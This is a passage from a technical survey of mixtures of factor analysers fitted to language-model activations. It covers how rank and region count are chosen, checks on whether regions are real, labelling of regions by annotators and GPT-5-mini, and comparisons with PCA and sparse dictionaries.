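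Bayesian PCA determines the rank during fitting. Bishop starts with d − 1 loadings and gives each loading wⱼ a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/αⱼ. The algorithm alternates between updating the loadings and setting αⱼ = d/‖wⱼ‖². A short loading gets a large αⱼ, which pulls it closer to zero at the next update. If the data don't support the loading strongly enough to offset this pull, it shrinks to zero.

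On 300 points in ten dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in three directions and 0.5 in the other seven, the method kept three axes. The number of axes rises with the amount of data and approaches d − 1, because with enough data the method can detect any difference in variance, however small. The chosen rank is therefore the number of axes the sample can support, rather than a fixed property of the distribution.

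The chosen rank need not be small either. On the three digits, Bayesian PCA again did best with six regions, but each region kept between 54 and 63 of its 63 possible axes. The log-likelihood on test images was −293, compared with −295 for the best fixed-rank mixture. For activations, starting with 4,095 axes in each of 32,000 regions would require more than 500 billion numbers, so one would have to start from a much lower maximum, such as 50.

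**A variational method** can set both K and the rank of each region. Ghahramani and Beal, in *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, average the likelihood over parameter values instead of choosing the best ones. This automatically penalizes large models, because a model that can produce many different data sets gives less probability to the one observed. The exact average is intractable, so the method maximizes F, a lower bound on its logarithm.

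Loadings shrink away much as in Bayesian PCA. A region whose data do not support its parameters loses all its responsibility, and the algorithm removes it. The algorithm adds regions by trying to split existing ones, which it picks at random with a preference for those that fit badly. A split usually lowers F at first, and the algorithm undoes it if F does not recover.

Ghahramani and Beal reported results only on artificial data, although they had also applied the method to a real-world digit classification problem. The method found all 18 clusters in a set with 50 points per cluster. In another test, six clusters in ten dimensions had true ranks of 7, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1. With 64 or more points per cluster, the method recovered every rank. With 32, it found six clusters but underestimated the two highest ranks as 6 and 3. With 16 or fewer, it merged clusters.

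Sixty-four points in ten dimensions is 6.4 points per dimension, while the largest mixtures of activations have 0.76 points per dimension. The comparison is loose because the amount of data needed also depends on how far the axes stand out from the noise, but it suggests that a method of this kind would choose fewer than 32,000 regions or ranks below 10 for the same activations. Growing a mixture from one region to thousands by separate splits, with more fitting after each split, would also be very slow. Held-out likelihood on a coarse grid is currently the most practical of the four methods for activations.

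### The cost of one rank for all regions

Shafran and colleagues give every region the same rank, ten, for simplicity. They describe this as a conservative approximation to the local dimension that also avoids poorly determined loadings. If a region needs more than ten axes, the mixture either splits the region or leaves the remaining variation to the noise matrix, which all regions share. If a region needs fewer, its last axes fit sampling noise.

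Their smaller mixtures suggest that no single rank suits every purpose. They tried ranks of 10 and 20 for a benchmark on the countries, continents and languages of places, and 25 and 50 for a multiple-choice benchmark. They concluded that the multiple-choice task needs a substantially higher rank. But that conclusion is based on task performance, which does not show how many axes best describe the activations.

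Measurements of local dimension address the question more directly. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) measured it for the fixed vectors that represent tokens, rather than for activations in context. For each token, the paper counted the principal axes needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance among its 1,200 nearest neighbours. The count varied between tokens, and tokens with low counts tended to have neighbours with related meanings. The counts also changed with neighbourhood size and the variance threshold.

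For activations, researchers often estimate dimension from the distances between neighbours instead. In a space of dimension D, the number of points within distance r grows like r^D, so the distance to the 128th neighbour is about 2^(1/D) times the distance to the 64th. This ratio is 2 on a line and 1.07 in ten dimensions. *Less is More* (2025) computed such estimates for each token and found them sensitive to neighbourhood size and sample size, though stable within a reasonable range of settings.

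Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, show that the number of different words in each sample can reverse a comparison of local dimension. In Qwen3-8B, nouns appeared to have a higher local dimension than prepositions when the sample of 10,000 nouns contained over 2,600 different words and the preposition sample contained about 43. When both samples had 25 words with 400 occurrences each, prepositions had the higher dimension.

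This happens because occurrences of the same word lie close together. If each word has m occurrences in the sample, a neighbourhood of fewer than m points can lie entirely within one word's cluster, and the estimate then measures how context changes that word. Once the neighbourhood reaches 2m points, both distances in the ratio extend to other words, and the estimate measures how the words are spread out. For neighbourhoods from 16 to 512 points, Osman and colleagues found low values in the first case and high values in the second, with the change occurring where this argument predicts.

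For a mixture, this suggests that the best rank depends on the number of regions. A region that holds one word probably needs fewer axes than a region that spans many, so keeping R at 10 may give too few axes when K is 1,000 and too many when K is 32,000. The dimension estimates cannot be used directly as the rank, because they count degrees of freedom on a possibly curved surface, and a curved line has one degree of freedom but can need several straight axes. Osman and colleagues also cite work showing that common estimators do not track the true dimension of neural representations.

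A practical compromise is to fit every region with a generous rank, such as 30, and then remove unneeded axes from each region. After orienting the loadings by the convention for principal axes, one removes an axis if doing so does not lower the likelihood of held-out activations in that region. This requires one large fit instead of many, but the regions are still those formed at the higher rank.

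### Why a good fit does not prove that regions exist

Tipping and Bishop fitted a mixture with 12 regions to a hemisphere, which has no natural divisions, so the mixture tiled it with flat patches. Rotating all the patches together by any angle around the hemisphere's axis would have fitted the underlying surface equally well, so no individual patch is meaningful, even though together they describe the shape accurately.

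A mixture can also divide a single cluster. Suppose activations in 4,096 dimensions are Gaussian noise around one centroid, with a standard deviation that varies uniformly between 0.9 and 1.1 from one activation to the next. They form one continuous cluster, but a mixture of two probabilistic PCA regions would split it into an inner and an outer shell. The split would raise the log-likelihood by about 9.5 per activation on both training and held-out data, and about 94 per cent of the activations would have a responsibility above 0.99 for one of the shells. Neither a higher held-out likelihood nor a confident assignment is therefore evidence of a gap between regions.

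Collecting more data does not make the inferred number of regions, K, more reliable. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied Bayesian methods that infer K from the data. They proved that if the true clusters differ even slightly from the assumed shape, the posterior probability of any particular K goes to zero as the amount of data grows. With enough data, the inferred density comes arbitrarily close to the true one. If the true density is not a finite Gaussian mixture, no mixture of K or fewer Gaussians can come arbitrarily close to it, so the posterior probability shifts to ever larger values of K.

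If the user caps K, the inferred number typically settles at the cap. Cai and colleagues found that in gene expression data from mouse cortex and lung tissue, the inferred number looked certain at each sample size but kept rising as the sample grew. There is no reason to expect activations to be exactly Gaussian, so one should not expect 100 million of them to reveal a true number of regions. K is better understood as a choice of resolution, which affects what the regions mean.

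### A procedure for checking the regions

The following checks catch different errors, so a user should run all of them at the chosen K and R.

1. **Separate the data by document.** Activations from one passage resemble each other, so a random split would put near-copies of training activations into the held-out set.
2. **Repeat the fit with different seeds.** Each run needs its own k-means start and preferably its own half of the documents, because runs that share their initial centroids will agree for that reason alone. One then assigns the same held-out activations with both mixtures and computes the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement over pairs of activations and is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. For each region, one also finds its best match in the other run and computes the affinity of the two local subspaces. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional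 space have an affinity of about 0.05.
3. **Compare held-out likelihoods.** The mixture should beat smaller mixtures and also a single Gaussian with a full covariance. That Gaussian has 8.4 million parameters, far fewer than a mixture of 1,000 regions, and 100 million activations are enough to estimate it well.
4. **Fit artificial data without regions.** One draws as many points from a single Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the real activations, then fits the same mixture in the same way. Regions with ten axes cannot represent a full covariance, so even here more regions may reduce the error. Only the amount by which the real activations exceed the artificial ones, in likelihood gain or in agreement between seeds, counts as evidence.
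5. **Repeat step 4 with realistic distances.** One rescales each artificial point about the mean so that its Mahalanobis distance matches that of a randomly chosen real activation. The cluster with two shells would pass step 4, because a single Gaussian has no such shells, but it would fail here.
6. **Look for gaps.** For two neighbouring regions, one projects their held-out activations onto the line between the centroids. Separate clusters usually leave a dip in the middle, while two tiles of a continuous surface do not.

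Disagreement between seeds is evidence that the individual regions aren't real, but the mixture may still model the density well, as on the hemisphere. Agreement doesn't establish that the regions are real, since an uneven but continuous cloud can lead every run to the same ones. With thousands of regions, probably only some will recur across seeds, and one can restrict interpretation to those.

Few of these checks have published results for activations. Shafran and colleagues measured reconstruction error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia, which tests the fit on held-out data but doesn't test the likelihood. They compared starting methods by training time, distances between centroids and final likelihood, but not by whether two runs find the same regions. They don't describe fitting the model to artificial data. They found that neighbouring regions often share a theme, which would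 be expected if the regions were tiles of a larger continuous area, but related, separate clusters would also produce this pattern.

The best evidence for real clusters comes from outside the mixture literature. Osman and colleagues measured the share of an activation's m − 1 nearest neighbours that belonged to the same word, where m is again the number of occurrences per word. In early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the share was close to 1. In the last layers it fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied samples, still far above the level expected without clustering, about one divided by the number of words. This supports regions that hold a single word, at least before the last layers, but it is not evidence for broad regions such as films. The samples also contained only selected nouns, so words left out could fill some of the gaps between clusters.

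### Activations unlike the training data

Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture's reconstruction error is high on a language, file format or type of prompt that was missing from its training text. They also acknowledge that more regions improve coverage of the training data but do not guarantee coverage of other data. Their Wikipedia test does not measure this failure, because The Pile also contains Wikipedia.

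An activation that fits none of the regions can be detected from its density, but not from its responsibilities. If an activation comes from a region, its squared Mahalanobis distance D² from the centroid averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. Suppose an unfamiliar activation has a D² of 6,000 for one region and 6,100 for the next best. If the two regions have equal shares and determinants, the first receives a responsibility of almost 1, with odds of e⁵⁰ to 1, even though the activation's D² is about 21 standard deviations above the average for that region's members.

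Tipping and Bishop used probabilities to reject the 5 per cent of images their digit classifier was least sure about, which reduced its error rate from 4.61 to 2.50 per cent. This removes images that could belong to two digits. An image of a letter might still pass if it resembled one digit much more than the others, even though its density under every digit model would be low.

An activation can be flagged as unfamiliar if its ln p(x) falls below the 1st percentile of the values for held-out activations from familiar text. Setting the threshold from data is safer than deriving it from theory, because real activations are not exactly Gaussian. A separate threshold on D² for each region also helps, because broad regions have low densities even for their own members.

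A check for unfamiliar inputs should flag activations whose D² is unusually small as well as those whose D² is unusually large. An activation exactly at the centroid has the highest density in its region, but its D² of zero is 45 standard deviations below the average, and almost no real activation lies there.

Small but important differences can still go undetected. An activation displaced by five noise standard deviations in one direction adds only about 25 to D², which has a standard deviation of 90. The displacement has to reach about 16 noise standard deviations before D² rises by three of its own standard deviations. So although a low likelihood is a good reason to distrust the assigned region, a normal likelihood does not show that the network is representing something the training text contained.

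## Reading the regions found in language models

A mixture describes a region only numerically, by a centroid, ten loadings and a share, so a researcher has to go back to the text to learn what the region represents. Each activation comes from one token in one passage, so the researcher can print the activation's context, meaning that token and the words around it.

### From a region to a name

Shafran and colleagues interpreted regions in four steps:

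1. Collect 25 contexts whose activations have a high density N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) under the region's Gaussian, and describe in one sentence what they share.
2. Label the region narrow if the contexts share a single token or a repeated phrase, and broad if different tokens fall under one theme.
3. Compute the local coordinates of the region's activations. For each of the ten loadings, take the 12 contexts with the largest coordinate and the 12 with the smallest.
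4. Describe the two groups separately, and label each one semantic or syntactic.

In the last step, annotators were told to imagine rewording the sentences. If the reworded sentences would still belong to the group, the pattern is semantic. A group of sentences about football passes this test, but a group of tokens that all follow an opening quotation mark does not. The two ends of a loading need separate descriptions because the loading's sign is arbitrary and the ends need not be opposites. For example, one end might hold sports leagues and the other museums.

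Choosing the highest-density contexts in step 1 can make a region look more uniform than it is, because their activations are the closest to the centroid. Ranking by responsibility instead produces many ties, because in double precision any responsibility with odds above about e³⁷ rounds to exactly 1, and in thousands of dimensions many activations exceed those odds. The "top 25" are then an arbitrary selection from the tied activations. Reading a random sample of the region's members alongside the densest ones shows whether the name fits the whole region.

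A language model wrote the descriptions. It was instructed to give a single interpretation and, if the examples were uninformative, the most concise summary of whatever pattern it could infer, so even a region without a theme gets a name. One can test a name by giving it to a second judge, along with unseen contexts from the region and its nearest neighbours, and counting how many the judge sorts correctly. A name as vague as "words in technical text" would fail because it fits the neighbours equally well.

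### One loading or the whole subspace

Any rotation of a region's loadings gives the same density, which limits what step 4 can establish. Suppose the contexts in a region vary in two independent ways, from sport to politics along z₁ and from past to present tense along z₂. Sorting contexts by a loading rotated 45 degrees means sorting them by (z₁ + z₂)/√2. Contexts with a value of 3 on this loading average 2.1 on both z₁ and z₂, so the top group consists of political sentences in the present tense. One annotator might correctly call the pattern semantic, and another might correctly call it syntactic.

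Distances between local coordinates avoid this problem because a rotation does not change them. Two political sentences in the present tense, for example, stay close together however the loadings are rotated. To interpret the whole subspace, Shafran and colleagues compared an activation with its ten nearest neighbours in local coordinates and the ten farthest points in the same region. They counted the activation's position as interpretable if it shared a concept with its neighbours that was absent or much weaker among the far points. Their interpretability comparison with sparse autoencoders relies on this test.

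The test would be stricter if it used a random sample from the region as the contrast instead of the farthest points. It should also exclude neighbours from the same document, which may resemble each other for trivial reasons. The model scales every local coordinate to variance 1, so distances in these coordinates count a difference of one standard deviation equally along the region's longest and shortest axes. Measuring distances between the offsets Wz instead gives each axis its actual length and is also unaffected by the rotation.

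### Narrow and broad regions

The following examples come from Shafran and colleagues. They inferred the variation in the last column from the words that became more likely when they added each loading to an activation.

| Region | Network | Type | Variation along three of the ten loadings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film and fiction genres | Llama-3.1-8B | broad | fantasy and adventure; television series; detective and spy stories |
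| The word "National" | Llama-3.1-8B | narrow | historic registers; sports leagues; committees and congresses |
| Organs of the body | Llama-3.1-8B | broad | the brain; genetics and immunity; blood, lungs and kidneys |
| Sleep | Gemma-2-2B | broad | sleep disorders; forms of the word "sleep"; waking and "until" |
| The word "developing" | Gemma-2-2B | narrow | symptoms; countries; drugs |

The "developing" region is the clearest example of a local subspace adding information beyond the centroid. The centroid identifies the word, and an activation's position around it indicates whether a patient, a country or a laboratory is developing something.

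Single loadings are easy to read even though their orientation is arbitrary, partly because of the choice of good examples. Activations within a region may also form clumps instead of varying smoothly as they would under the model. If the contexts of "developing" form separate clumps for symptoms, countries and drugs, the most extreme points in almost any direction will come mainly from one clump. The description of that end is then accurate, but the loading is not a special axis for the concept, and another training run could reach the same clump along a different loading. Clustering the local coordinates within the region would find such clumps directly.

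In both networks, larger mixtures had a greater share of narrow regions. These became dominant in Gemma, but most of Llama's regions were still broad in a mixture of 32,000. Shafran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token and Llama's mainly by meaning, and suggest that differences in normalization and attention may contribute. Depth is an unlikely explanation, because the layers they chose lie at almost the same relative depth in both networks. The networks also differ in size and training data, so comparing two sizes of the same model would be a useful next step.

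These shares count every region equally, however many activations it holds. A narrow region for a common word such as "in" may hold far more activations than a broad region about films. The precision of the shares is also unclear. Shafran and colleagues report sampling 250 regions from every mixture and 600 in total, but 250 from each of the twelve mixtures would be 3,000. If the total is right, they sampled 50 regions per mixture, and a share near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

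They also found that loadings were more often syntactic in narrow regions and semantic in broad ones. Yet the overall share of semantic loadings rose with the number of regions, even though more of the regions were narrow. The shift towards narrow regions should by itself have lowered that share, so semantic loadings must have become more common within narrow regions, broad regions or both. The reason may be that a large mixture can give a frequent word one or more regions of its own. Within such a region, the form of the word is constant and mainly its context varies.

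### How reliable the labels are

Shafran and colleagues used GPT-5-mini for the labels and compared a sample with human judgments. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

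| Task | Sample | Agreement between humans | Agreement of GPT-5-mini with humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad or narrow region | 29 regions | κ = 1.0 | κ = 1.0 |
| Semantic or syntactic loading | 58 loadings | mean κ = 0.29 | mean κ = 0.44 |

The instructions made perfect agreement on region type more likely, because they made the task almost mechanical: if the token is always the same, the region is narrow. The sample is also small enough to miss some disagreement. If annotators disagreed on 10 per cent of all regions, a sample of 29 would still contain no disagreement about 5 per cent of the time. Even so, the distinction between broad and narrow regions is clearly easy to apply, and the difference between Gemma and Llama does not depend on subtle judgments.

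For the loadings, Shafran and colleagues report a kappa of 0.29 between human annotators. They call this moderate, but if both labels are equally common, it means two annotators agree on about 65 per cent of items, when guessing would give 50. GPT-5-mini's higher agreement with the annotators is somewhat reassuring. If all errors are independent and the labels equally common, the two kappas imply that each human mislabels about 23 per cent of loadings and GPT-5-mini about 9 per cent. But this calculation assumes that every loading has a correct label, which the rotation example gives reason to doubt.

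GPT-5-mini also passed a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators. The test leaves out one human at a time and compares how well the model and that human agree with the others. GPT-5-mini won all three comparisons, but the test included an allowance of 0.1 in the model's favor, so it could win while doing slightly worse than the human. The test was also easier to pass because the human annotators rarely agreed with each other.

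The annotators could also answer that a group had no pattern. Both the humans and GPT-5-mini rarely chose this option, and Shafran and colleagues left it out of the results. Its rarity doesn't establish that the loadings are interpretable, because a meaningless loading could produce the same result. All 12 contexts at one end of a loading come from the same region, so they share the region's theme even if the loading adds nothing. For example, every group in the "National" region contains the word "National".

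This could also produce the link between region type and loading type. An annotator who describes what 12 contexts have in common will tend to report a shared token in a narrow region and a shared topic in a broad one, regardless of the loading. A simple control would be to also show annotators groups of 12 random contexts from the same region. If they find a pattern in those just as often, the labels describe the regions and not the loadings. It would also help to ask annotators what distinguishes one end of a loading from the other, instead of what the contexts at each end share.

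### Groups of neighbouring regions

Some concepts extend over several regions. To find them, Shafran and colleagues built a graph linking each region to those with the nearest centroids by Euclidean distance. Starting from one region, they collected its neighbours, then the neighbours of those, and so on. One group covers emotions, with separate regions for feelings such as happiness and surprise.

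They also measured how common this is, using 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 regions. GPT-5-mini compared the contexts of each region with those of its three nearest neighbours and counted how many neighbours had the same theme. At least one neighbour shared the theme for 61 per cent of the regions, at least two for 36 per cent, and all three for 20 per cent. These figures imply that an average of 1.17 of the three neighbours, or about 39 per cent, shared the region's theme.

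A comparison with randomly paired regions is missing. The next table gives the results expected if every neighbour had the same independent chance of sharing the region's theme.

| Chance that a neighbour shares the theme | At least one of three | At least two | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 per cent | 14 per cent | 0.7 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 27 per cent | 3 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
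| 27 per cent | 61 per cent | 18 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 39 per cent | 77 per cent | 34 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Observed | 61 per cent | 36 per cent | 20 per cent |

For distance to be irrelevant, about 39 per cent of random pairs would have to share a theme. That seems too high for themes as specific as emotions or organs, but less implausible for common themes in The Pile, such as punctuation, program code or formal prose. The true rate for random pairs is probably well below 39 per cent, but we don't know how far below, so we can't tell how much of the 61 per cent is due to proximity.

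The observed numbers are also more uneven than any row of the table. All three neighbours match over three times as often as they would if each had an equal 39 per cent chance of matching, and more regions than predicted have no matching neighbour, which lowers the figure in the first column. Some regions therefore lie in areas with a consistent theme, while others are isolated or have no clear theme. Very general themes could add to this pattern, because a region about "formal writing" would match almost any neighbour.

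The human checks covered the labels for regions and loadings, but not these comparisons. GPT-5-mini was instructed to be conservative and usually to answer zero if the main region had no clear theme, which lowers the rate. It was also instructed to accept related but slightly different themes, and was told that the aim was to find out whether nearby regions form a broader theme. Both could raise the rate. Repeating the comparison with three random regions, and with the 100th, 101st and 102nd nearest, would show how quickly themes change with distance and make it possible to subtract most of these biases.

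Shafran and colleagues interpret such groups as concepts with a nonlinear shape. A group of related regions alone does not show this, because a flat cloud with more than ten wide axes would also need several regions. If the cloud is flat, the group's centroids and loadings would all fit in one subspace of moderate dimension. Applying PCA to them together would show whether they do.

### Regions in vision-language models

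Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, later fitted the same kind of mixture to two networks that process images as well as text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Both networks convert an image into a grid of patches and pass them through the same residual stream as the text tokens. They fitted 8,192 regions with ten axes each at three layers of both networks, using captioned photographs. Because an image produces far more patches than its caption has tokens, they sampled the same number of each, up to ten per photograph.

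They called a region mixed if neither image patches nor text tokens made up 80 per cent of its activations.

| Network | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 mixed regions | 55 | 472 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 mixed regions | 61 | 128 |

This measurement is easier to interpret than the neighbour rates because its chance level is known. With equal numbers of patches and tokens, a region that formed regardless of input type would be about half image and half text, and would count as mixed. But even at the highest count, about 94 per cent of regions were almost entirely image or almost entirely text.

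The differences between layers also fit the designs of the two networks. LLaVA receives image features only at the input, and its patches and words gradually come to share regions. Qwen3-VL adds image features again at several early layers, which Kachko and colleagues consider consistent with its high count in early layers. They report that these trends persist when they change the number of regions, the rank or the 80 per cent threshold.

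The researchers randomly chose 1,000 regions at each layer and named each one by showing a vision-language model the cropped image patches and text snippets for the 25 activations with the highest responsibility. One mixed region in LLaVA contained rockets and space launches, and one in Qwen3-VL contained polar bears. These are selected examples, so they show that a mixed region can have one theme across images and text, but not how often this happens.

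A retrieval test provides evidence that needs no labels. Kachko and colleagues described each activation by its responsibilities and its responsibility-weighted local coordinates, then used this description to match photographs with pictures of the written class name. At the deepest layer they tested in Qwen3-VL, the first result was correct for 48.6 per cent of queries, compared with 14.9 per cent for the original activations. Activations in different regions have almost no similarity under this description, so the improvement suggests that photographs and written names of the same thing often share regions. However, the written names were also presented as images, and the method improved on the original activations in only some of the settings they tried.

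### Earlier evidence of clusters

Researchers found clusters in the activations of language models well before anyone fitted a mixture of factor analyzers to them. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) reported isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces in the activations of language models from the same generation as BERT (2018). *Less is More* describes it as one of the first qualitative analyses of this kind.

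In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) used a method closer to the mixtures discussed here. They divided the activations of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa into clusters with k-means, ran PCA in each cluster and removed the leading axes. They then measured how well the similarity between activations matched human ratings of sentence similarity. On one standard benchmark, removing global axes raised the correlation for GPT-2 from 0.25 to 0.56, while removing each cluster's own axes raised it to 0.62. The leading axes therefore differ between clusters, but accounting for this added only about 0.01 for RoBERTa and less for BERT.

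Most of these clusters contained punctuation, and others contained common words such as "the". To find out what their axes represent, Rajaee and Pilehvar used 200 groups of six sentences, where the sentences in each group had the same structure but different meanings. The nearest neighbours of a full stop or of "the" often came from a sentence with the same structure, but less often after they removed the axes. This result agrees with the finding that narrow regions vary syntactically, and it doesn't rely on annotators. The same test on the local coordinates of a modern mixture would be more convincing than labels with a kappa of 0.29.

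The 2021 paper on isotropy had found GPT-2's activations to be evenly spread in all directions within clusters, but Rajaee and Pilehvar found them far from even. They attribute the disagreement to cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. If activations lie along a line on both sides of the origin, positive and negative similarities cancel, and the average similarity is near zero even though the activations vary in only one direction.

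### Evidence of low local dimension

Shafran and colleagues also cite two newer studies as evidence that activations have few local degrees of freedom. Neither study divided activations into regions.

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, compared two kinds of dimension in the activations of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and several sizes of Pythia, a family of research models. The number of principal axes needed for 99 per cent of the variance was around 1,000 and grew in proportion to the number of entries in each activation vector. An estimate based on the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours was around 10 and did not grow. A strongly curved surface with few degrees of freedom would be expected to give these results, and flat pieces could cover such a surface. The results support a continuous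 surface as much as they support separate clusters.

Lee and colleagues give one estimate for each data set and layer, so they don't show whether the dimension varies across activation space. But their estimate of about 10 for artificial sentences is probably relevant to narrow regions. The last word of each sentence came from a list of 50, and each sample had 10,000 sentences, or about 200 for every final word, so an activation's two nearest neighbours probably came from sentences with the same final word. If so, the estimate describes how context changes the activation of a single word, which is the variation that the axes of a narrow region have to capture.

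Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, used groups defined in advance, by subject. They recorded the last-token activations of 11 models on abstracts of scientific papers from six subjects and ran PCA separately for each subject. Often, fewer than 10 per cent of the dimensions accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, 10 per cent is about 410 axes, some forty times the ten that each region has in the mixtures of Shafran and colleagues. A subject such as physics would therefore correspond to many regions, and the result provides little evidence about whether ten axes are enough for any one of them.

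Saglam and colleagues also found that a flat boundary could separate most pairs of subjects without error. This worked for all 15 pairs in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and for 13 in layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B. With up to 20,000 abstracts per subject, having thousands of dimensions does not guarantee this result. It supports the idea that different areas of activation space have different themes in the same two networks that Shafran and colleagues studied. But a flat boundary can also divide a continuous cloud, so separable subjects need not have a gap between them.

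## What a mixture captures that a global basis or a sparse dictionary does not

Global PCA, a mixture and a sparse dictionary all approximate activations with flat pieces of space, but they use very different numbers of pieces. PCA with R axes has one piece, which passes through the mean of the data. A mixture of K components has K pieces, one through each centroid. A sparse dictionary has one piece for every combination of directions that can be active together.

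| Method | Flat pieces available | Description of one activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global PCA with R axes | 1 | R numbers |
| Mixture of K regions with R axes each | K | region label and R numbers |
| Sparse dictionary of M directions, s active | M! / (s!(M − s)!) | s labels and s numbers |

The last formula grows very quickly. For Gemma-2-2B, Shafran and colleagues compared reconstruction error with that of an SAE with about 65,000 directions. If 50 of those were active at a time, there would be about 2⁵⁸⁶ combinations, while the largest mixture has 32,000 regions. A mixture is therefore much less flexible than a dictionary, and any advantage it has must come from that restriction.

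### A mixture is a dictionary with few allowed combinations

Shafran and colleagues write the mixture's reconstruction as a single matrix product, x̂ = A b(x). The matrix A lists every centroid and every loading side by side:

A = [μ₁ W₁ μ₂ W₂ … μ_K W_K].

The matrix has K(1 + R) columns, one for each region's centroid and R for its loadings. The vector b(x) holds their coefficients, which are the responsibility rₖ for region k's centroid and rₖẑₖ for its loadings. With 32,000 regions and ten axes each, the matrix has 352,000 columns. A typical activation uses only 11 of them, because one region has nearly all the responsibility.

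A sparse dictionary could contain the same columns as the mixture. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it would need each loading twice, once in each direction, for a total of K(1 + 2R) entries. With the right 11 entries active, it would reconstruct each activation exactly as well as the mixture does.

A mixture groups directions by region and ties each group to a location in activation space. A region's loadings become active only together with its centroid, and their coordinates measure the offset from that centroid. In the region for the word "developing", for example, the axis that distinguishes countries from drugs applies only to activations near that word. In a sparse dictionary, an entry for countries can be active anywhere, and nothing links it to "developing".

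The two methods also select their columns differently. An SAE activates an entry when one linear function of the activation exceeds a threshold, so the boundary is always flat. A mixture compares Gaussian densities, so the boundary between two regions with different covariances is a curved, quadratic surface. An SAE might therefore fail to activate the right 11 columns even if its dictionary contained them all.

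### Regions with unrelated axes

A mixture has the greatest advantage over PCA when the axes of different regions are linearly independent. Suppose there are 100 regions with ten axes each, and all the axes and centroids point in independent directions. The axes span 1,000 dimensions and the differences between centroids span another 99, so PCA needs 1,099 axes to reconstruct every activation, while the mixture needs a region label and ten numbers for each one.

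PCA does poorly in this example even if some error is acceptable. If the centroids lie close together and all the local axes are perpendicular and have the same variance, each global axis accounts for 0.1 per cent of the total variance. Ten global axes then capture 1 per cent of it, while ten local axes per region capture all of it. With 373 such regions, PCA would need all 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's activations to capture all the variance.

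If all 100 regions have the same ten axes, PCA needs at most 109 components, ten for the variation within every region and up to 99 for the differences between the regions' means. The mixture would learn the same ten axes separately for each region.

The average of the projection matrices UₖUₖᵀ over all regions shows where a fitted mixture lies between these extremes. The columns of Uₖ are perpendicular unit vectors that span region k's ten-dimensional local subspace. If the regions share their axes, ten eigenvalues of the average equal 1 and the rest are 0. If 32,000 regions have unrelated axes in 4,096 dimensions, all the eigenvalues are close to 10/4,096, or 0.0024. An eigenvalue of 0.5 means that, on average, half of the squared length of its unit eigenvector lies within the local subspaces. A global method could also find such a direction.

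### Curved features

Some features vary along a curve, which a chain of regions can approximate with short straight pieces. Whether this improves on PCA depends on how many dimensions the curve passes through.

A circle lies in a plane, so PCA with two axes reconstructs it exactly. A mixture of eight regions with one axis each divides the circle into eight arcs and replaces each arc with a straight segment, leaving an average squared error of 0.05 per cent of the squared radius. The mixture's advantage is a local coordinate that gives the position along an arc as a single number, whereas PCA gives two numbers that have to be converted into an angle. Like PCA, a sparse dictionary represents the circle exactly, using three directions 120 degrees apart with at most two active.

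A closed curve with the ten coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, ..., cos 5t, sin 5t depends only on t, but it bends through all ten dimensions and has the same variance in each. PCA captures 10 per cent of the variance with one axis and still misses 10 per cent with nine. A mixture of 32 regions with one axis each misses about 0.04 per cent. It also has a simpler coordinate than PCA with a few axes.

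A dictionary could also place 32 directions along this curve and activate two neighbouring ones at a time. This would approximate every point closely, but a researcher would still have to find out which directions make up the curve. A mixture only partly solves this problem. Each region describes one stretch of the curve, but the regions are unordered, so the researcher has to join the stretches by comparing their centroids and axes.

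### Independent features

The strongest objection to mixtures is that an activation can represent several unrelated things at once. Suppose a network has 100 feature directions and any three can be active together. There are 161,700 ways to choose three, and each choice spans a different three-dimensional subspace, so a mixture with three axes per region needs a separate region for every choice.

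| Data | Global PCA | Mixture | Sparse dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 regions with ten unrelated axes each | 1,099 axes, all in use | 1,100 vectors, 11 in use | 2,100 directions, at most 11 in use |
| 100 independent directions, three active | 100 axes, all in use | 646,800 vectors, 4 in use | 100 directions, 3 in use |

Dividing 100 million activations among 161,700 regions would leave about 618 for each. Raising the rank reduces the number of regions needed, since a region with ten axes can span ten of the directions and so cover 120 choices of three. But the mixture would still need at least 1,348 regions, and each would treat ten directions as variable when only three are active.

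The problem is worse under superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. The number of possible combinations far exceeds the number of activations anyone could collect. A mixture can still fit such data approximately by using its regions for the features that move activations farthest. Weaker features end up as loadings in some regions and as noise in others. This is consistent with *Structuring Sparsity*, where a mixture could not recover shapes that had been added together.

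A mixture can use its local axes, rather than more regions, to represent some features that vary independently. Suppose each activation is the sum of one vector for its language and another for its topic, with ten languages and 100 topics. A dictionary needs 110 directions. A mixture could use 1,000 regions, one for every combination, or 100 topic regions in which nine axes describe the differences between languages. The second option uses fewer regions, but it learns the same nine axes separately for every topic.

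### What one region can learn from another

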